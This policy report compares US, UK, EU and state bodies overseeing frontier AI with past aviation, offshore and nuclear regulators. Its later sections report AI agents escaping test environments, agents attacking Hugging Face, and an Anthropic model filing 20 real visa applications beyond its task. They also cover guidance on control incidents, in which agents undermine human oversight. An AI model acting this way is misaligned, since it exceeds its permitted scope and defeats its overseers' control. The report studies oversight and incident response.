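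The FAA had long delegated some of its checks to manufacturers' employees, because it had never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. In 2005, nine years after it lost its legal duty to promote aviation, it adopted a system that let manufacturers choose those employees. Congress had removed that duty but still wanted aircraft approved quickly, and in a law signed weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, it told the FAA to make fuller use of the system.

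The 1996 change may have done some good that the MAX inquiries were not looking for. American airlines had an excellent safety record in the following decades, although better cockpit technology and the airlines' own safety programmes are at least as likely to explain it. But the change could not give the FAA its own knowledge of Boeing's software. In December 2020 Congress addressed that problem more directly by restricting what the agency may delegate and giving it a say over which Boeing employees do the delegated work.

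### Norway's split and change of name

Norway reorganised its offshore regulator without a recent disaster, so the effects of the reorganisation are easier to separate from those of a disaster. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate had managed the country's oil and gas resources and also regulated safety. On 1 January 2004 the government moved the safety staff into a separate Petroleum Safety Authority. The United States attempted the same separation seven years later, after Deepwater Horizon. Norway's regulator already had a strong reputation before the split.

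In 2019 Norway's Auditor General published an investigation of the authority. The auditors examined particular cases and found that its inspections had limited effect on how companies dealt with safety problems. Inspectors identified faults and companies promised to correct them, but the authority did not always check that they had. The auditors also thought the authority should use stronger measures sooner when a company failed to act.

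The Norwegian system depends heavily on trust and dialogue between companies, unions and the regulator. Its defenders say this brings problems into the open, which is a reasonable claim that a few difficult cases don't refute. But fifteen years after the regulator was separated from resource management, its inspectors were not quick to use their powers. The auditors did not compare the authority with the old directorate, so they could not say whether it had become stricter or more lenient since 2004.

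On 1 January 2024 the Petroleum Safety Authority became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority. The old name no longer described its work, which had grown to include offshore wind, carbon storage and seabed minerals. No accident had prompted the change, and the oil and gas inspectors kept their powers. Comparing their inspection reports and enforcement orders from 2022 and 2025 would therefore test the effect of renaming more fairly than the American drilling regulator's case does. Researchers would still have to check that the new duties had not taken inspectors away from the oil platforms.

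## Renamed AI testing bodies in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments have renamed the public bodies that test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As with Norway's offshore regulator, no accident prompted the change, and no inquiry had found that the bodies were failing. They test models, often before release, and publish guidance. Unlike typical regulators, they can't license a model or fine a company, and they usually see unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. Their oversight therefore depends on what they test, what they publish and whether anyone acts on the results.

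### Three names in three years

President Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to help carry out his October 2023 executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute's first strategy aimed to advance the science of AI safety and spread good practice, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024).

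On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute, however, had no power to limit anyone. According to the same statement, the centre would stay inside NIST and continue to test models.

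On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes the order's stated reason, that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. The order gave CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By the afternoon of 30 September, NIST had also retitled its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence* (2017), although the page still linked to an "AI Risk Management Framework".

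A group of outside organisations that advises NIST, which began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, has also changed its name. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* calls it the NIST AI Consortium, while ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls it the NIST SI Consortium. The word "safety" has gone, but the consortium now has a task group for what most people would call safety work, monitoring and containing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

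### The official task lists, line by line

The Commerce Department gave CAISI six tasks in 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six in the same order.

| Task | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Help industry together with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other parts of NIST | Help industry together with "NIST staff" |
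| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Focus on cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Same |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the use of foreign systems and international competition | Included | Same |
| Look for security flaws, hidden behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Included | Same |
| Develop test methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Included | Same |
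| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure American dominance of standards | Work on standards with the Information Technology Laboratory | Work on standards with "NIST staff" |

On paper, the 2026 change was almost entirely a renaming. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" and otherwise changed only its description of which colleagues the centre works with.

The 2025 change was larger. The 2024 strategy was about the science and practice of AI safety, but the word "safety" does not appear in the six tasks. Assessing Chinese rivals and opposing foreign regulation were new priorities. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, nevertheless wrote that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) argued instead that the renaming marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards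 speed and competition. Both were partly right, because the centre went on testing for the same dangerous capabilities but the government had changed what it wanted the tests for.

Some of the centre's six tasks also conflict. It is the industry's main contact in government, and it is supposed to protect American companies from foreign rules while looking for dangers in their products. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. Here, though, the two jobs may help each other, because a company that sees the centre as friendly is more likely to hand over an unreleased model. If so, the multitask model set out earlier gives no reason to separate them. But the centre might avoid embarrassing companies to keep its access, and outsiders would not easily notice.

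### What the centre tested, and with what money

The original institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The centre that succeeded it dropped "safety" from its name but kept testing, and made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well. It had completed over 40 evaluations by May 2026. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that testing had carried on as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment work at OpenAI who joined the institute in 2024, was still its head of AI safety.

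In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed the details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. The removal may not have affected any test, but it made it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies had agreed to.

The count of evaluations is also a weak measure because an evaluation may be a long search for ways to misuse a model or a quick run through a standard set of questions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight, so an agent that made a serious mistake along the way can still pass. He says there is no standard process for testing how safely agents behave. If the centre started examining every step an agent takes,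 it would probably complete fewer evaluations but learn more from each.

The American body's funding has barely changed. Congress allowed the original institute up to $10 million in 2024, and the centre's allocation is still $10 million a year, although there are now more models to test and they are far more capable. The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reports that the British body has almost six times the American funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios differ, perhaps because the writers counted different years or different money, but by either one the American centre has far less money.

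Leadership has been much less stable. The first director left in February 2025, before any renaming. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

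It is also unclear how much the tests mattered. In 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its models Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the centre and its tests seem to have had little influence.

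### Whether the centre has stopped publishing

In October 2026, CAISSI released guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. Three weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is wrong if taken literally.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices address a "control incident", in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that break the operator's limits on its task or undermine human oversight. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A company should check that its monitoring works, keep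 evidence, shut down the unwanted activity and strengthen containment before it lets agents resume. It should then tell the people affected, the government and the public.

This is serious safety guidance from a body whose name doesn't include "safety". The new name did not produce this guidance, since the project was under way before the order. NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May, with more than 400 participants, and the White House had asked for work of this kind in July 2025. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on that workshop. The report came from NIST as a whole, so it is weaker evidence about CAISSI.

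The more specific complaint, about reports on particular models, is better supported. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited several unnamed people who said the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. Transformer also dates the halt to June.

This halt had at least one exception. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, six days after Hsiao's article. NIST's news list also includes an evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from before the halt. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the centre did not need permission to test them and had no trade secrets to protect.

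In late 2024, by contrast, the original institute and its British counterpart published joint results for new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most likely, the American public can still learn about the centre's assessments of Chinese models but now gets little or nothing about the leading American ones. Part of that shift may have begun well before the June instruction, since the 2025 task list had made adversaries' systems a priority.

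Published reports are therefore a poor guide to how much testing the centre does. Suppose, hypothetically, that it tests 20 models one year and publishes four reports, then tests 40 the next year and publishes none. Someone counting reports would conclude that testing had collapsed when it had doubled. Publication is still valuable because it lets other researchers find mistakes and puts more pressure on companies to fix what the testers found than a private report, which a company may ignore.

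Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That month five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration about its unexplained restrictions on access to new models, and asked for an unclassified answer. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration had by then completed a voluntary framework for testing models before release but hadn't disclosed its contents. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The secrecy goes well beyond one small centre, so the centre's name is an unlikely cause.

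### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. A Reuters story from October, published by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, cites a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

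If that is right, the White House was involved from about April 2026, the month it removed Burns and long before the centre became CAISSI. The order matters because readers who learn of the new name and the new bosses in the same week may assume that one caused the other.

| Date | Name | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | CAISI | New name and new task list |
| April 2026 | CAISI | White House removes the director; Lutnick invites two of its officials to co-manage |
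| May 2026 | CAISI | Commerce Department removes details of testing agreements from its website |
| June 2026 | CAISI | Administration reportedly stops reports on leading models |
| September 2026 | CAISSI | Terminology order brings the latest name |
| October 2026 | CAISSI | Incident guidance appears; plan to move three officials becomes public |

There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the centre's leaders closer to where the president's staff make decisions about AI. The Mythos episode supports this, because technical staff are harder to leave out of a decision when they work near the people making it. Supporters also think the move could bring the centre prominence and money, both of which it needs, with $10 million a year and no permanent director. Trump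 has since set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, and the centre would probably have even less say than before if nobody there knew it.

Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry or the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security question that calls for discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The published accounts contain no example of an altered finding, but outsiders could not detect one if the centre no longer publishes its findings on American models.

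I would worry most about the informality of the centre's reporting line to the White House. In Japan, nuclear staff met industry ministry officials without keeping proper minutes, and the public learned of the meetings only from a leak. An informal reporting line has the same weakness, because no document sets out what the White House may ask for and Congress has nothing to amend. Bills to give the centre a basis in law could fix this. Until one passes, the centre may take instructions from outside NIST, even though it is formally part of NIST.

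### Britain's change from safety to security

Britain dropped the word "safety" first, on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He promised that its work "won't change". But the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

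Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the government's promise, when it founded the institute in November 2023, to examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original.

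The institute's work supports Kyle more than the promise does. In May 2024, nine months before the renaming, it published test results for five models. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to act as agents, and the strength of safeguards against misuse, but not bias. So the government seems mostly to have dropped work that it had announced but the institute had done little of. That is still a loss to people who wanted a public body to test models for discrimination. Kyle said that other programmes in his department would cover the subject, but those he named promote good practice and don't examine frontier models.

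Kyle (2025) also wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, whether open or closed. He warned that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. At least at first, the institute did not take "security" to mean only hostile states and criminals, though it could easily have done so. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

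The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected instead to the institute's partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory. The statement described this as a turn towards using frontier AI models, with all their weaknesses, for military purposes. Kyle's letter described the collaboration as already under way, so the announcement may have mostly publicised an existing relationship. The objection could still prove right if the institute ends up helping the armed forces use models it is also supposed to test.

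On the day Kyle renamed the institute, his department also announced an agreement with Anthropic to promote economic growth. A separate unit negotiated it, so the testers weren't asked to promote growth themselves. But the minister responsible for finding faults in Anthropic's models was now also responsible for a partnership with the company. This conflict was less noticed, though reformers have split up safety regulators over conflicts not much worse.

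The British institute's funding before and after the renaming can be compared only roughly. The government gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million in 2023, but this was not an annual budget. If the American centre has $10 million a year, the ratio in the Associated Press story implies about $80 million a year for the British institute in 2026. The renaming clearly did not leave the institute short of money, and it has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. It has had only an interim director since September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. That appointment fits the word "security" in the institute's new name, though it came seven months after the renaming.

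### What the pair shows

Both governments dropped "safety" within four months of each other, and the two bodies then went different ways.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| New name | June 2025, "standards and innovation" | February 2025, "security" |
| Tasks | New list, with more on foreign competition | Bias excluded, crime added |
| Money in 2026 | $10 million a year | Six to eight times as much |
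| Leadership in 2026 | One director lasted four days, the next a few months | Interim director since September 2025 |
| Flaws credited to it in company reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

The last row comes from Transformer and concerns the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how safe their new models are. The American centre may also have found flaws and reported them privately, or the companies may have left its findings out of the documents. Still, outsiders can see that British testers found problems the companies thought worth publishing, which is about the best public evidence of useful work that a body without legal powers can produce.

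Dropping the word "safety" from its name probably did not cause the American centre's troubles. The British institute dropped the word too, and it seems to have grown more influential. The American troubles mostly date from April 2026, ten months after the centre's first renaming, and they have more direct explanations. The White House removed a director it disliked and then stopped the reports, and Congress never provided much money.

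Carvao could fairly answer that the same change of priorities produced both the 2025 name and the decisions of 2026, and that the name was an early warning. That is plausible for the United States, but treating such a name change as a warning in general would have misled anyone watching Britain, where testing continued after a similar change and a fund for research on control followed. Two bodies are also a very small sample, and they started with different budgets. The word "security" may have protected the British body by giving it allies in defence and intelligence that "innovation" did not give the American one.

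Britain's experience is also relevant to the argument over the White House, because it shows that a testing body can evidently be close to the head of government and still have its findings appear in public. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Such closeness seems less of a problem when the body has enough money and keeps publishing than when it lacks both.

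### The Pentagon's new sign

The terminology order also renamed an office that does not regulate safety. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which supplies the armed forces with AI tools, became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said that programmes, contract competitions and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the order does not change existing regulations or mark a technical milestone, since researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities.

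This looks like only a change of name, and if the programmes continue as Stanley promised at the time of the announcement, it will support the view that a new title alone changes nothing. However, the office's listed leadership also changed. The office moved its website from AI.mil to SI.mil, and by late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions had named more people. Spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence. An unnamed source said that its director had left and that several other senior posts were empty.

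Changing a word in the name can't have emptied those posts. More likely, officials were rebuilding the website anyway and used the occasion to remove names, or left names out because people had gone. A renaming can give an office a pretext for becoming less open, even when it doesn't affect the work.

Governments usually rename a regulator because it is in trouble, so its later performance reflects the trouble as well as the name. The order is easier to study in this respect because the president renamed AI offices across the government together, whether they were doing well or badly. The British institute, which the order doesn't cover, could serve as a comparison. Researchers could count the evaluations and guidance that CAISSI and the British institute each produced in the year before and the year after 29 September 2026. They would have to allow for the White House's role in CAISSI, which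 had already begun, and would need CAISSI to disclose how many models it had tested.

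## New bodies to oversee frontier AI, judged by past cases

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke out of the settings in which companies were testing them. That summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form but, when the copy failed to load, found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete applications. These incidents did far less harm than an oil platform explosion, but governments responded much as they have after past disasters, by announcing new bodies and new powers.

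### The Super Intelligence Force

President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee led by officials who already have other jobs, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committee adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to make recommendations.

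MeriTalk reports that Trump described the committee's purpose as keeping America ahead in AI and protecting the interests of all Americans. These mandates compete, and the committee has no known power to inspect, license or fine. It answers to the president and his chief of staff, and published accounts mention no budget or staff of its own. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but objected that nobody knew what authority the new role had, or whether it included developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

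At the task force's first meeting, the members set up three committees and a risk study under David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. They discussed no new laws or rules. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the final recommendations must also cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether the task force might be a public relations exercise, which is essentially Edelman's argument about symbolic reform.

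Clayton has shown the most interest in incident reporting. He said on 17 October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that his committee is considering making reports mandatory. That would be a substantial change. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. But the administration had announced no reporting requirement by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

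By then the committee was also discussing relief from legal consequences, but accounts differ over who would get it. A Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News describes a request that agencies limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report more. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Geller's version is more likely, because CNA's account also covers banks, energy firms and other potential victims. If he is right, AI developers have been promised no relief, and the committee's earlier warnings to them still stand.

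Any penalty would have to come from another body. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, and the FTC took steps toward legal action over the safety of AI products soon after the September meeting between Trump and the companies. The actions of Ferguson's FTC may therefore be the best test of the Super Intelligence Force.

### The Justice Department's task force

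The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Two senior officials chair it, and its members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the department. Its duties, according to National Law Review, include organising criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommending enforcement priorities and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

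Unlike Clayton's committee, this one belongs to a department that can issue subpoenas and prosecute. However, the memorandum mainly covers misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and a company whose agents escape during a test doesn't fit that description well.

The task force can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges involving AI. According to National Law Review, this tends to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. Coordination could keep prosecutors from working against each other, but it could also let a few officials in Washington discourage a case before it starts. Comparing the number of cases prosecutors propose with the number they bring would help show which happens.

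### Voluntary tests and voluntary audits

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up government testing of AI models before release. Companies choose whether to take part, and the order gave no one the power to demand a model or block its release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from the same month, describes the government as a partner to innovators and says it should "not stifle them". CAISSI, the government's testing centre, still has $10 million a year.

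At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. Duball calls the approach self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the commitments "morally binding," but they have no legal force.

The companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but they don't establish what the auditor must examine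 or what happens if the auditor finds a serious problem.

Some auditors have complained about this too. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a column by another auditor on Federal News Network, argues that honest firms need protection from rivals who undercut them by doing poor work. Both writers would profit from rules that favour established auditors, but they have a point, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick an undemanding one. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can already restrict what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. The Federal Aviation Administration had a related problem when it let Boeing choose the employees who checked Boeing's aircraft.

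### Bills before Congress

The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISSI a basis in law, $100 million a year and the power to license auditors. That would change three items on the checklist: legal duty, money and powers. The budget would be ten times the current one and probably larger than the British AI Security Institute's. Licensing would also answer Desai's question, since a careless auditor could lose its license. But licensing auditors would not give CAISSI power over models, and an auditor who thinks a model is dangerous could still only say so.

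Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes its main parts:

- The largest developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.
- Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.
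- The government could block a model only to prevent a disaster that was foreseeable and close at hand, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape.
- Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

The last two parts put the burden of proof on the government. In Britain's offshore industry the burden is on the company, which can't operate an installation until HSE has accepted its safety case. Japan's nuclear regulator could likewise use its own order to stop a plant from moving fuel. A court adds protection against an unreasonable official, but the department would need enough technical knowledge to persuade a judge quickly about a model that its developer understands far better. Anthropic would be among the companies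 covered, so it has an interest in a high threshold. It is also proposing duties that its rivals don't currently have.

A divided government will decide whether any of this becomes law. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted for a bill, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 more House votes. Wiblin thinks that incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protection might attract that much support, but that strong general regulation probably would not.

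Congress is also arguing about its own structure. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a select committee on AI because it would take work from their committees. Their opposition is consistent with the view of political theorists who see structure as a way of holding on to power.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body legal power over frontier AI. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied to developers since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

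So far the Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra ones for developers of the most powerful models. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The whistleblower channel could be the most useful of these, because an insider told Japan's regulator about the false earthquake data at Hamaoka.

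In early November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the Commission always starts with requests for information and could also open investigations. This suggests the Office had not yet opened a formal investigation, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU in October as investigating the two companies.

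Whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing is also disputed. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU won't apply the rules to a model in testing unless it escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, some of the Office's authority begins only after a model has escaped. A company could challenge that reading in court, so the first large fine may take years to settle.

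Critics want the Office to go further. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges EU leaders to use the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and to verify what companies declare about their computing power and test results. Verification matters because nuclear inspectors in both Pennsylvania and Japan relied on companies' own records, and serious problems stayed hidden as a result.

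The Office may also have a conflict between enforcing the rules and promoting AI. Uuk reports that its staff briefed advisers on both enforcement and innovation work at a meeting in November. Its parent body, the Commission, is trying to spread the use of AI in Europe. No published evidence shows that promotion has weakened enforcement. Most of the leading frontier companies are American, which may make it easier for a European regulator to be strict with them.

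### California, New York and Illinois

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), one newer law creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and another sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

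On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for much stronger state powers. California would set baseline standards, require independent tests throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If the legislature agreed, the state would have a power close to a regulator's power to close a plant, but it would be of little use without staff who could recognize an emergency.

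New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and puts a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The thrift study gives some reason for optimism about giving new work to an established supervisor with firm habits. New Zealand's mines inspectorate is the counterexample. Bank examiners may also know little about AI agents.

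Illinois has also legislated on audits. All these state laws are vulnerable to federal action, and Anthropic's draft bill would override some of their rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but different rules in several states would give researchers comparison groups that a single national regulator cannot.

### Which bodies can refuse, penalise or insist

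The cases in mining, drilling and nuclear power suggest asking whether each body also promotes the industry, whether it can refuse or punish companies, and whether it can get information that a company would rather withhold.

| Body or proposal | Does it also promote AI? | Can it refuse or penalise? | Does access depend on consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes | No, though agencies run by its members can | Yes |
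| Justice Department task force | Yes, through its advice on laws | The department can prosecute | No, prosecutors can use subpoenas |
| CAISSI under the June order | Yes | No | Yes |
| Auditors under the Accord | No, but companies pay them | No | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, if CAISSI keeps its present tasks | It could license auditors | Uncertain |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | No, though the rules for models in testing are disputed |
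| California's recommendations | Not as part of this role | Yes, including emergency shutdowns | No, if they become law |

The Justice Department can punish a company, but prosecutors usually act after the harm. The EU AI Office is the only body in the table that combines existing legal powers with a continuing duty to supervise frontier models. Like some of the others, it also promotes AI. It would be a mistake to reject it for that conflict of duties alone, since deaths in American coal mines fell fastest while the inspectors still worked for an agency that promoted mining.

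### Lessons that writers on AI take from older industries

Several writers have looked to older regulators for ways to oversee AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and incident reporting, and considered licences like those in aviation and power generation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI developers could write safety cases for particular uses of a model, as nuclear and aviation companies do for their own hazards.

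The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government engineers crash cars themselves and publish the results. Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. Hoefer draws on mature safety systems, which study near-misses as well as accidents. The October guidance from NIST and two security agencies follows this idea and defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

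Others doubt that these regulatory models would transfer well to AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examined whether governments could approve frontier models as they approve medicines. They saw several difficulties, including defining the product and judging harms that nobody can yet estimate. They didn't reject approval altogether, and thought better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation might help.

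The speed at which AI models change is a serious objection to older forms of licensing. Japan's nuclear regulator usually took years to approve a reactor, and an AI company will replace its model several times in that period. A safety case is more flexible because the company can revise the argument when the model changes, but the regulator still needs staff to read it. HSE's offshore division needed hundreds of staff, even though the basic design of the platforms it assessed stayed the same for decades.

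Companies hold most of the expertise in frontier AI, which is another objection to new oversight bodies, but the same is true in other industries. Boeing understood its flight software better than the aviation regulator did, and Chubu's earthquake specialists were able to mislead Japanese officials for years. These cases support giving a regulator its own testers and direct access to data rather than leaving the industry to check itself.

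AI also lacks a long accident record, so nobody can say how often a catastrophe might happen, and a decade without a rare disaster proves little. Smaller incidents are common enough to help show whether their rate has changed. As an example calculated for this report, suppose agents escape at random 20 times a year on average, which is an invented rate. The chance of seeing 10 or fewer escapes in a year would be only about 1%, so a year with 10 would be good evidence that the rate had fallen.

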